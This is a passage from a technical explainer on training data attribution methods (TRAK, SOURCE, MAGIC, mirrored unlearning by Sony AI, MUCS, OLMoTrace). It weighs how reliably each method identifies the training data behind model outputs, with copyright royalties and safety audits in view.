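| {1, 2} | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 4} | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| {3, 4} | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. For m subsets, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)). With four subsets, that is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ordering would give a correlation of 1, and random scores would give a correlation of 0 on average.

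Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the training data, and averaged the outputs of five models trained on each subset. They averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries.

The LDS depends only on the rank order of the outputs. Multiplying all four weights by ten would leave the LDS at 0.8, although the predicted outputs would be absurd. A high LDS is therefore weak support for dividing money in proportion to the attribution scores.

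### TRAK: a few models and compressed gradients

TRAK replaces most of the retraining with gradients. Park and colleagues train up to about a hundred models on random subsets and use each model to compute a gradient for every training example. The gradients are too large to store and compare directly, because even a small CIFAR-10 classifier has about 10 million parameters.

Random projection shrinks each gradient to a manageable size by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, which turns 10 million entries into, say, 4,000. Each new entry is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. This approximately preserves how well any two gradients line up, which the attribution score depends on. With 4,000 entries, the typical error in the dot product of two gradients is about 1.6% of the product of their lengths.

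TRAK then treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. This reduces training to logistic regression, a classical statistical method with a known formula for the effect of leaving out an example. In simplified form, the score of training example i for query q is

φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) × (1 − pᵢ),

where φ is a projected gradient, Φ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example i. The first part has the same form as an influence function, with a matrix of only 4,000 rows in place of the Hessian. The last factor reduces the score of examples that the model already gets right with confidence. Finally, TRAK averages over the models and sets small scores to zero.

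On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 models, and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from only five training runs. TRAK with 100 models did about as well as datamodels fitted on 50,000 models at finding small groups of training examples whose deletion flips an answer. However, its scores for individual examples correlated at only 0.26 with the datamodel weights, compared with 0.03 or less for the influence functions and other gradient methods that Park and colleagues tried. TRAK seems much better at finding a group that matters than at measuring how much each example in it contributed.

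Their fact-tracing experiment supports the same conclusion. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% when the model was trained without the training examples TRAK selected, by 12% without the texts that stated the facts, and by 10% without the examples BM25 selected.

### SOURCE: following an example through training

TRAK and influence functions mostly use the finished model. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the effect of an example through the training run. Reducing an example's weight in one update shifts the parameters slightly, and every later update changes that shift. In a direction where the loss has curvature σ, an update with learning rate η (the size of the training step) multiplies the shift by 1 − ησ.

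With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, almost none of the shift remains after 100 updates, because 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003. With a curvature of 0.001, 99% remains. The effect of an early example can therefore disappear in steep directions while persisting in flat ones.

Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step, which takes too much memory for large models. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced, divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradients and curvature stay constant within each one. The researchers typically used three segments and six saved checkpoints. In a segment of K updates, SOURCE multiplies an example's average gradient in each direction by

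(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ,

where an influence function without damping would use 1/σ. For the steep direction above, both give about 1. For the flat direction, SOURCE gives about 10 and the influence function gives 1,000, because the influence function assumes that training continued until it reached the minimum. Damping roughly corrects this error, but someone has to choose its size, while SOURCE calculates the correction from the learning rate and the number of updates.

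Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, on tasks that included image classification, text classification and language modelling. With scores averaged over ten trained models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, where it still beat the other methods in a removal test. It takes about six times as much computation as the EK-FAC influence functions it builds on.

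SOURCE can also separate stages of training. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on digits rotated by several angles, then on digits rotated by a different angle, and asked how the first set affected the final model. SOURCE did well, whereas TRAK and influence functions had to treat both sets as one. An auditor needs this separation to tell whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test it on a large language model in these experiments.

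### Why one retraining is not enough

Because two runs on identical data can give different outputs, a single retraining after a deletion mixes the effect of the deletion with luck.

Suppose removing a song raises the loss on a query by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a researcher trains once with the song and once without it, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.14, fourteen times the effect. For the average effect to be two standard errors from zero, she would need about 800 runs with the song and 800 without.

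Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the problem as a sum. If f is the output of a retrained model and f̂ the prediction, then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²],

where E is the average over random seeds. A better attribution method can reduce the first term. It can do nothing about the second, which is the variation between runs on the same data. When Bae and colleagues removed only one example at a time, every method's correlation with retraining dropped sharply. This could be a failure of the methods, or it could mean that the retrained models gave no stable answer to predict.

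The usual remedy is to average over several training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) object in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that an average can hide an example's effect. Suppose a model always outputs 5 when trained with an example, but without it outputs 0 in half the runs and 10 in the other half. The mean is 5 either way, so a method that predicts average outputs would give the example a score of zero.

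They define an example's influence as how removing it changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They measure this change by the shift in the mean, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which describes how far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. To estimate it without retraining on the reduced data, they train several models on the full dataset and use unrolled differentiation to predict how each would have come out without the example.

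In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the mean most. Removing its neighbour shifted the mean only modestly but made the results vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used the method to find handwritten digits that changed the variance a lot but the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. These are small tests, but the distinction could matter to a safety auditor, because a training example that makes one run in twenty produce a dangerous model has little effect on the average but a very important effect on the worst cases.

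### MAGIC: fixing the random choices

Ilyas and Engstrom deal with the noise by asking how one particular model would have turned out without a given training example, with the same starting parameters and data order, rather than how models would turn out on average. This removes the second term in their equation.

MAGIC then calculates the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. It starts with the finished model's loss on the query and works backwards through the training run. At each update, it calculates how much the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final loss, then adds up the contributions over all updates. It stores only a few intermediate models and recomputes the rest. The underlying calculation comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

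When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss. The LDS does not test this, but proportional payments would require it.

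These scores are not directly comparable with TRAK's 0.355, which comes from removing half the data and averaging over seeds. MAGIC makes a straight-line prediction from the full dataset, so its predictions get less accurate as more data is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test over ten seeds and found an LDS of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases.

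MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning a small change in an example's weight must have a small and regular effect on the result. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Developers can modify the procedure to meet it. They can also train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only the later training, but then the data used in those first steps gets no score.

The main drawback is that every query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. A safety auditor can average the loss over 500 harmful replies and treat the result as a single query. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC this way in robotics, to score demonstrations by their effect on one measure of performance. But a royalty system has to attribute each song separately, so 500 songs need 500 passes.

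Chen and colleagues tried to reduce that number. One pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, so their method SPELL measures a few well-chosen combinations and estimates the individual scores from them. These are the results for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed:

| Backward passes | LDS, CIFAR-10 classifier | LDS, fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
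| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Their other method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of exact scores with a relative error of only 16% using 100 passes on CIFAR-10, but its LDS was 0.34. The error measure gives most weight to queries with large scores, so it could be low even if MAGE did badly on many other queries. In a royalty system, the totals would then be accurate, but payments for many individual songs would be unreliable.

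Fixing the random choices also affects what a result proves. A copyright dispute usually concerns one released model, so a claimant may well want the result for that model. But the developer could reply that the song mattered only because of the random order of the training data. A safety team choosing data for its next model instead needs the average over seeds, which it can get by applying MAGIC to several training runs.

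### Where methods that follow training go wrong

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues examined the errors of approximate methods that follow the training run. They did not test MAGIC. For their ground truth, they left an example out of a single update, completed the run as before, and recorded the change in loss. They sorted the errors into three groups.

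The first comes from formulas that don't match the training procedure. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW, which raised the rank correlation with the ground truth from 0.48 to 0.84 on GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate they tried. On Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

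The second error comes from the straight-line approximation and remains even with the correct formula. It grows with the learning rate. At the highest rate tested on Llama, even the AdamW formula reached only 0.28. The error also grows with the number of updates that follow the example, because each one adds some error. An example from the last batches therefore gets a more reliable score than one from the first. This makes the scores fairly well suited to auditing short fine-tuning runs, but less suited to calculating royalties, since the accuracy of a musician's payment would depend on when her song came up in training.

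The third error comes from rounding and from slight differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. It was small, and it also affects real retraining.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the straight-line error for each example without retraining. On two small networks that classify handwritten digits, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. If this correlation holds for larger models, an auditor could use the estimates to discard the least reliable scores before deciding what to delete.

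## Unlearning an output to find its sources: Sony AI's work on music and images

In mirrored unlearning, a researcher makes the model unlearn a generated track, checks which training songs the model then handles worse, and treats those songs as the track's sources. With 115,000 songs, this takes one round of unlearning instead of the 115,000 needed to unlearn each song in turn and measure how much worse the model then handles the track.

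### Why the two directions should agree

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed the swap in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that two effects are correlated across the training data: the change in the loss on a test item when a developer retrains without a given training item, and the change in the loss on that training item when the developer retrains with the test item added.

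For influence functions they are identical, because the Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the two gradients in the formula doesn't change the score. But this only shows that the estimates agree, and those estimates describe very small changes in an example's weight.

Ko and colleagues therefore also measured both effects by retraining. For logistic regression on three image collections, the effects of individual images had correlations of 0.97 to 0.998 and rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. For a small neural network, the randomness of training hid the effects of single images, so they compared 30 groups of training images and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.98. They had mislabelled between 0% and 100% of the images in each group to make the groups differ enough. Wrong labels hurt a model's performance on clean test images, and training on clean images makes a model worse at reproducing wrong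 labels, so the label errors alone could account for much of this correlation. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the swap would pick out the right songs from a correctly labelled collection.

There is still no general proof that unlearning the output identifies the same sources as unlearning each training item, and duplicates suggest one way the results could differ. If a model reproduces a song that appears ten times in its training data, making it forget the output completely would probably raise the loss on all ten copies. Every copy would then get a high score, even though removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A rights holder might well prefer the high scores.

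The studies that followed assume that forgetting an output mirrors the effect of removing its sources. At most, they test the rankings this assumption produces. The method is attractive because it is fast. It needs gradients only for the output and can just run the model on the training data. In one measurement by Ko and colleagues, computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as running the model and used five times the memory.

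### Forgetting one picture without wrecking the model

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, worked out the method for generated pictures. Simply raising the loss on a picture x̂ makes a model forget unrelated things too. Ideally, the researchers would minimise

−L(x̂, θ) + the sum of L(z, θ) over all training images z,

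which pushes the loss up on the picture and holds it down on everything else. Recomputing the sum at every step would be far too slow. Near the trained parameters θ₀ the gradient of the total training loss is close to zero, so they approximate the sum, apart from a constant, by its curvature:

−L(x̂, θ) + (N/2) (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀).

N is the number of training images and F is the Fisher information matrix. In practice, F holds one number per parameter, the average of its squared gradient over the training data. A large number means that the training data depends heavily on that parameter. The update that follows from this objective, with step size α, is

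θ ← θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(x̂, θ).

If two parameters have the same gradient but one has a Fisher value ten times as large, it moves a tenth as far. The score of a training image is then its loss after the forgetting minus its loss before:

score(z) = L(z, θ after) − L(z, θ₀).

For a single small step, this difference is approximately (α/N) ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(x̂), which is an influence function with F in place of the Hessian. Unlearning by one small step therefore isn't really independent evidence, because it estimates roughly what an influence function estimates, with a cruder approximation of the curvature than K-FAC provides.

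Wang and colleagues ran a removal test on a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures and each attribution method, they deleted the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked photographs and retrained the model from scratch. With 4,000 deleted, the loss on the generated picture rose by 0.0098 for unlearning, 0.0096 for D-TRAK (a version of TRAK for diffusion models), 0.0081 for similarity between DINO image embeddings, and 0.0035 for random deletion. The standard errors for the first three were about 0.0003, so unlearning and D-TRAK performed about equally well on this measure, though D-TRAK's deletions changed the pixels of the regenerated picture more.

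The Fisher penalty turned out to be essential. Without it, deleting the photographs that unlearning selected had no more effect than deleting random ones.

### Sony AI's music study

Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, applied the method to music at Sony AI, a research arm of the Sony Group. They trained a diffusion model that turns text descriptions into music, using a private collection of 115,000 tracks totaling 4,356 hours. Making the model forget one track took a single update and about 20 minutes on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Measuring the loss on the whole collection afterwards took about five hours on eight H100s.

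To check the method, Choi and colleagues made the model forget 40 of its own training tracks, one at a time, and ranked the whole collection by how much the loss on each track increased. The forgotten track should come first, and with the best settings it always did. The software pads short tracks with silence up to two minutes, and when the model also had to forget this silence, the forgotten track's average rank dropped to 6,616. Masking the silence during forgetting solved this. Choi and colleagues updated all the transformer layers, because updating only the small set of weights that had worked best for Wang and colleagues gave an average rank of 103.

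This check shows that the forgetting affects the track it targets. The measured quality of the model's music barely changed, so the forgetting seems to have little effect on the rest of the model. But finding a track that is itself in the training data is the easiest case, because the track and its source have the same gradient. A new track may be influenced slightly by thousands of recordings. The researchers had also used the same 40 tracks to choose their settings.

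Choi and colleagues then generated 16 new tracks and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods. The correlation was 0.56 with a comparison of the model's internal activations, 0.46 with a general audio embedding, 0.32 with an embedding designed to recognise different versions of a song, and 0.11 with a method that breaks the model's prediction down into contributions from training examples. Nobody knows the true sources of the 16 tracks, so we can't tell from these correlations which method is right. They did not report retraining the model without the top-ranked recordings. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that removing those recordings would have changed any of the 16 tracks.

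In February 2026, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei went well beyond the research paper, reporting that Sony's technology could quantify artists' contributions, for example as 30% the Beatles and 10% Queen. The trade publication Complete Music Update pointed out in *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) that the paper gives scores for tracks and no percentages for artists.

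Turning scores into shares requires a rule, which the study does not provide. Suppose three recordings score 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each score by the total gives shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. The softmax function, which Choi and colleagues use in one graph to make the scores add up to one, gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the first recording's share is a third larger. The rule would also have to specify how to treat recordings whose loss falls, and whether an artist's share is the sum over all of that artist's recordings.

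Nikkei also reported that the technology can compare AI-generated music with existing songs when a developer won't cooperate. That comparison measures resemblance, and the unlearning experiments provide no evidence about how well it works.

Outside researchers have had little chance to test the music method. Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, built a benchmark from 648 music models, each fine-tuned on one to six known clips, but left out Sony's method, partly because its code was not public. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, object that the method gives only one number per recording, while a copyright analysis considers melody, harmony and rhythm separately. A high score could come entirely from a shared drum sound.

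Unlearning may be better suited to cleaning data. *Towards Blind Data Cleaning* (2025) applied it to a model that separates a recording into its instruments. The researchers made the model forget a few recordings they knew were clean. They then removed the training songs whose loss changed least, which they expected to be noisy, and retrained the model. As in a safety audit, the retrained model shows whether the deletions helped.

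### MUCS: bounded forgetting and a fairer score

In May 2026, Serrà and colleagues, also at Sony AI, published a successor called MUCS (mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew). They tested it on images and made three main changes.

They continue training a copy of the model on its original data, instead of using a Fisher penalty, while raising its loss on the generated picture. To limit the forgetting, they first measure the loss of an untrained network with random parameters. The generated picture's loss counts only up to that level, and the forgetting stops once the loss reaches 95% of it. A picture that is hard to forget therefore gets more training steps than an easy one, and the model is never pushed to extremely high losses.

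MUCS also draws 100 noise samples once and uses them to measure the model's loss on every training image, both before and after forgetting. A diffusion model's loss on a picture is its error in recovering the picture after someone adds random noise, and it varies a lot with the noise. If the two measurements use different noise, the difference between them may be mostly chance.

Finally, they normalised the score. For each noise sample, MUCS computes

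(loss after − loss before) / (loss after + loss before),

with a tiny constant added to the bottom to avoid division by zero, and averages the results. Here is what this does to two training images with the same rise in loss:

| Loss before | Loss after | Plain difference | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 1.10 = 0.09 |

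Subtraction treats the two images alike, even though the model's error doubled on the first and rose by a fifth on the second. It also favours images that the model already handled badly, because a small proportional change in a large loss can be greater in absolute terms than a large proportional change in a small loss.

For the removal test, Serrà and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, the paintings of ArtBench-10, and the captioned photographs of COCO. They generated 20 pictures. For each picture, they deleted the 2% of training images that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the picture again from the same random noise. When they deleted images at random instead, the new pictures looked strikingly like the old ones, even with a large part of the data gone. Deleting the images that a good method ranks highest should change the pictures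 more than random deletion does.

They repeated this six times, for 120 pictures in total. The figures below give the probability that a picture changes more after a method's deletions than after random ones, averaged over four measures of similarity. A method no better than random deletion would score 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
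| DAS (influence-based) | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| D-TRAK (influence-based) | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINO embeddings | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| Ko and colleagues' unlearning | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| Wang and colleagues' unlearning | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

MUCS clearly outperformed the other methods on the first two collections. On COCO, its lead over the best competitor was statistically significant on only one of the four measures, and it scored below both embedding methods on another. DINO came fairly close to MUCS on average and took about 12 seconds per picture, compared with 57 minutes for MUCS on one H100.

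Shared noise contributed the most. Without it, the average score on COCO fell to 0.61, which removed more than half of the advantage over random deletion. Replacing the normalised score with plain subtraction lowered the average by about 6%, and replacing the bounded forgetting with a fixed number of steps lowered it by about 4%.

The last row of the table is surprising because the same method had matched or beaten every competitor on loss in its own removal test two years earlier. Serrà and colleagues used a different kind of diffusion model and tuned the older unlearning methods only on CIFAR-10, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair. They also found that this method tended to select the same training images for different pictures: 26–40% of the images it selected for one picture were also selected for another, compared with 2% by chance. Because of this overlap, the test deleted fewer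 images for this method than for the others.

The result casts doubt on the music study, which relied on the same Fisher-weighted forgetting and plain subtraction. The music study used different settings, so the failure on images doesn't prove that it failed too. But Serrà and colleagues argue that deleting and retraining is the only reliable way to assess attribution in diffusion models, and they reject the linear datamodeling score. By that standard, Sony's music method, which Serrà helped develop, has not been validated. The group's complaint that existing methods are too unreliable for practical use seems to apply to it as well.

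Even the MUCS test doesn't show that the list of images selected for each picture is right, let alone that the scores within a list are in the right proportions, and both matter for royalties. The researchers deleted the images selected for all 20 pictures at once, so a picture may have changed partly because of deletions made for the other 19. Serrà and colleagues also note that forgetting an output does not establish that a training item caused it.

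### Extending the idea to text

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) apply mirrored attribution to open-ended text. They make two copies of a language model and use Fisher-weighted steps to train one to forget a generated passage and the other to learn it better. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies, so a high score doesn't show whether the text made the passage more or less likely.

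The researchers trained two small GPT-2-style models, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and the other on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. When the Wikipedia model generated a sentence describing ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", the top-ranked training text contained exactly those words.

Their main test takes the highest-ranked texts, trains the model on them for one more step, and measures how much the probability of the generated passage changes. These are the average changes in per cent:

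| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |
| BM25 word search | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko text embeddings | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Random texts | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 42.8 |

The method did best with longer lists, but BM25 and Gecko each found a more influential single text than it did on one of the two collections. Using both copies also helped. For the top three Wikipedia texts, the change was 101.2%, compared with 83.4% with forgetting alone.

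However, this test is biased towards the method. The method takes a few steps on the output and measures the effect on the training texts, while the test takes a step on the training texts and measures the effect on the output. For small steps, both effects depend on how well the same two gradients align. A high result therefore mainly shows that swapping the output and the training texts works for small updates to a finished model, as theory already predicts. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would have generated if it had never been trained on those texts.

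Berdoz and colleagues also retrained models from scratch after deleting the top 20, 50 or 100 texts for each of four Gutenberg passages. Deleting the texts their method ranked highest raised the loss on the passages more than deleting those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This is the right kind of evidence, but four passages and a tiny model provide little of it. Scaling up would be hard because scoring the training texts takes two full passes over the training data, which the researchers consider impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

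## Searching the training text for matches: OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. It looks for stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds because it doesn't estimate any effect of training.

Ai2 released OLMoTrace in April 2025 for its OLMo language models, which have public training data. Clicking a button under an answer highlights the phrases that match the training data and shows the documents that contain them alongside. The index for OLMo 2 32B, the largest of these models, covers 3.2 billion documents, including fine-tuning examples as well as pretraining text (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

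### A sorted list of every position in the text

Reading trillions of tokens afresh for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers sort the text in advance, using a structure called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text. "To be or not to be" has six suffixes, one for each word. In alphabetical order, they are:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
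4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. For example, the fifth and sixth entries begin with "to be". To find a phrase, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion entries takes about 40 steps, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

The same search also finds the longest match. Suppose a model's answer contains "not to worry". The text doesn't contain this phrase, but the search ends where it would have been, between the third and fourth entries. One of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the phrase, here "not to". OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the answer in parallel, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A match cannot continue past a full stop or a line break, so a copied verse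 of a song would appear as several one-line matches.

Most of the remaining matches are uninteresting, so OLMoTrace keeps only one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each match, it multiplies together the frequencies of the words in the training text, then keeps the matches with the lowest products. Five words that each make up 1% of the training text have a product of 10⁻¹⁰. Three words that each make up 0.001% have a product of 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest matches, but these led to less relevant documents.

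The program then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, picking them at random if more than ten contain it. A novelist whose sentence appears on a hundred websites might therefore see only other people's copies of it.

### Ranking the documents with BM25

OLMoTrace ranks these documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. BM25 adds up a score for every query word that the document contains. In a common version, for a document of average length, the score is

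the sum over shared words w of IDF(w) × 2.2f / (f + 1.2),

where f is how often w occurs in the document and IDF(w) measures how rare the word is. If n out of N documents contain the word, then IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

Suppose "Warsaw" occurs in 1,000 of a million documents and "the" in 900,000. Their IDF values are 6.9 and 0.1, so sharing "Warsaw" with the query counts about 66 times as much as sharing "the". Each repetition of a word adds less than the last, so ten occurrences count about twice as much as one. The full formula also lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more of the query's words by chance.

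The whole system runs on ordinary processors and stores its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, it took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and retrieve the documents.

A human expert rated the documents from an early version on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The top document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the same version. Its scores were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. After they tuned the system using GPT-4o's ratings, its scores rose to 1.82 and 1.50, but they report no human ratings of the final version. GPT-4o gave 63% of the top documents a 2 or 3 and rated the rest off topic or too general. The ratings concern only the topic, so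 a document could score 3 without having affected the answer.

In November 2025, Ai2 extended the tool, now spelled OlmoTrace, to its next generation of models. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. Any developer could run the same search on its own training data, but outsiders can search only what a developer has made public. Some public collections are already easy to search through a separate service built on the same search engine, which processes most queries in tens of milliseconds, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*.

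### Finding a statement of a fact is different from finding its cause

Embedding search compares the content of texts rather than their exact words. It represents each text as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in Google's Gecko model. It then ranks training texts by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding search can match "physician" with "doctor", which BM25 can't. But it may also give a high score to a sentence that names the wrong capital of Poland, because the topic is the same.

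Researchers have compared both kinds of search with gradient methods on fact tracing, the task of finding the training texts that taught a model a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for this task. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia and kept the facts that it got right after this training but not before. They counted the sentences that stated those facts as the correct sources.

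The metric was mean reciprocal rank, which gives a method 1 point if its top-ranked text is correct, 0.5 if the first correct text comes second, 0.1 if it comes tenth, and so on, and averages these points over all queries. BM25 scored 0.78. Embeddings taken from mT5 itself scored at most 0.64, and TracIn, which adds up the similarity between two texts' gradients at several points in training, scored at most 0.62. The comparison favoured these two methods, because they only had to rank a few hundred candidates.

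TracIn did better with gradients from before fine-tuning (0.62) than from during it (0.49). Gradients computed before a model has trained on a sentence can't reflect what it learned from that sentence, so TracIn seems to have worked partly as another measure of resemblance. Akyürek and colleagues blame much of its poor performance on saturation, in which the gradient is close to zero once a model has learned a fact and so reveals little about where the fact came from.

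They also built a dataset of made-up facts, in which the same entity could appear as "entity-4" in one text and "IV-entity" in another. On this dataset, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Only about half of BM25's top ten texts stated the fact, compared with over 99% of TracIn's. BM25's advantage on real facts therefore depends a lot on shared wording.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, called C4, and traced 5,415 facts. They measured how often a text that stated the fact appeared in a method's top ten. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten texts and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer:

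| Method | Fact in top ten, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | Fact in top ten, C4 | Change in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar (gradient-based) | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The two searches were much better at finding a statement of the fact, but TrackStar's texts did more to raise the probability the model gave to the fact. Even sentences that the dataset marked as stating the fact raised that probability by only 0.52% on average, less than TrackStar's texts did.

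Chang and colleagues conclude that a text that states a fact is not necessarily one that influences the model. The extra training step is imperfect evidence for this because it measures how much a finished model can still gain from a text, and a sentence that taught the fact early in training may have little left to add. It also favours gradient methods, as does the similar test that Berdoz and colleagues used. The deletion and retraining experiment by Park and colleagues is stronger evidence.

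Some of TrackStar's top results could support a fact without stating it. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top text was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, it was a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were irrelevant. The top text for the claim that Cadillac originated in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and games.

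Lexical and gradient methods may therefore both be useful and still disagree about which texts matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found this when they compared the rankings directly in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*.

### What a match proves

An OLMoTrace match proves that a phrase in the model's answer also appears in the training data, but not that the answer would have been different without the document containing the phrase.

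The document OLMoTrace displays may not be where the model learned a phrase. When Liu and colleagues asked an OLMo model for a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the model could have learned it from many other texts, such as reviews, scripts and jokes. A royalty system that paid for the displayed match would pay the fan who wrote that story.

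A match in the training data also doesn't show whether a model memorized a sum or calculated it. Anthropic had traced the internal calculations one of its models uses to add 36 and 59. Ai2 then found the sum and its answer several times in its own training data, and GeekWire reported this as a sign that models may simply repeat what they have seen. But Anthropic had studied a different model with different training data, and a model that can add would also answer 95. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a model on sums absent from its training data.

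The OLMoTrace paper warns that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence that the output is true. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior research director at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, spoke less carefully at the same briefing, saying that the tool turns "a black box to a glass box".

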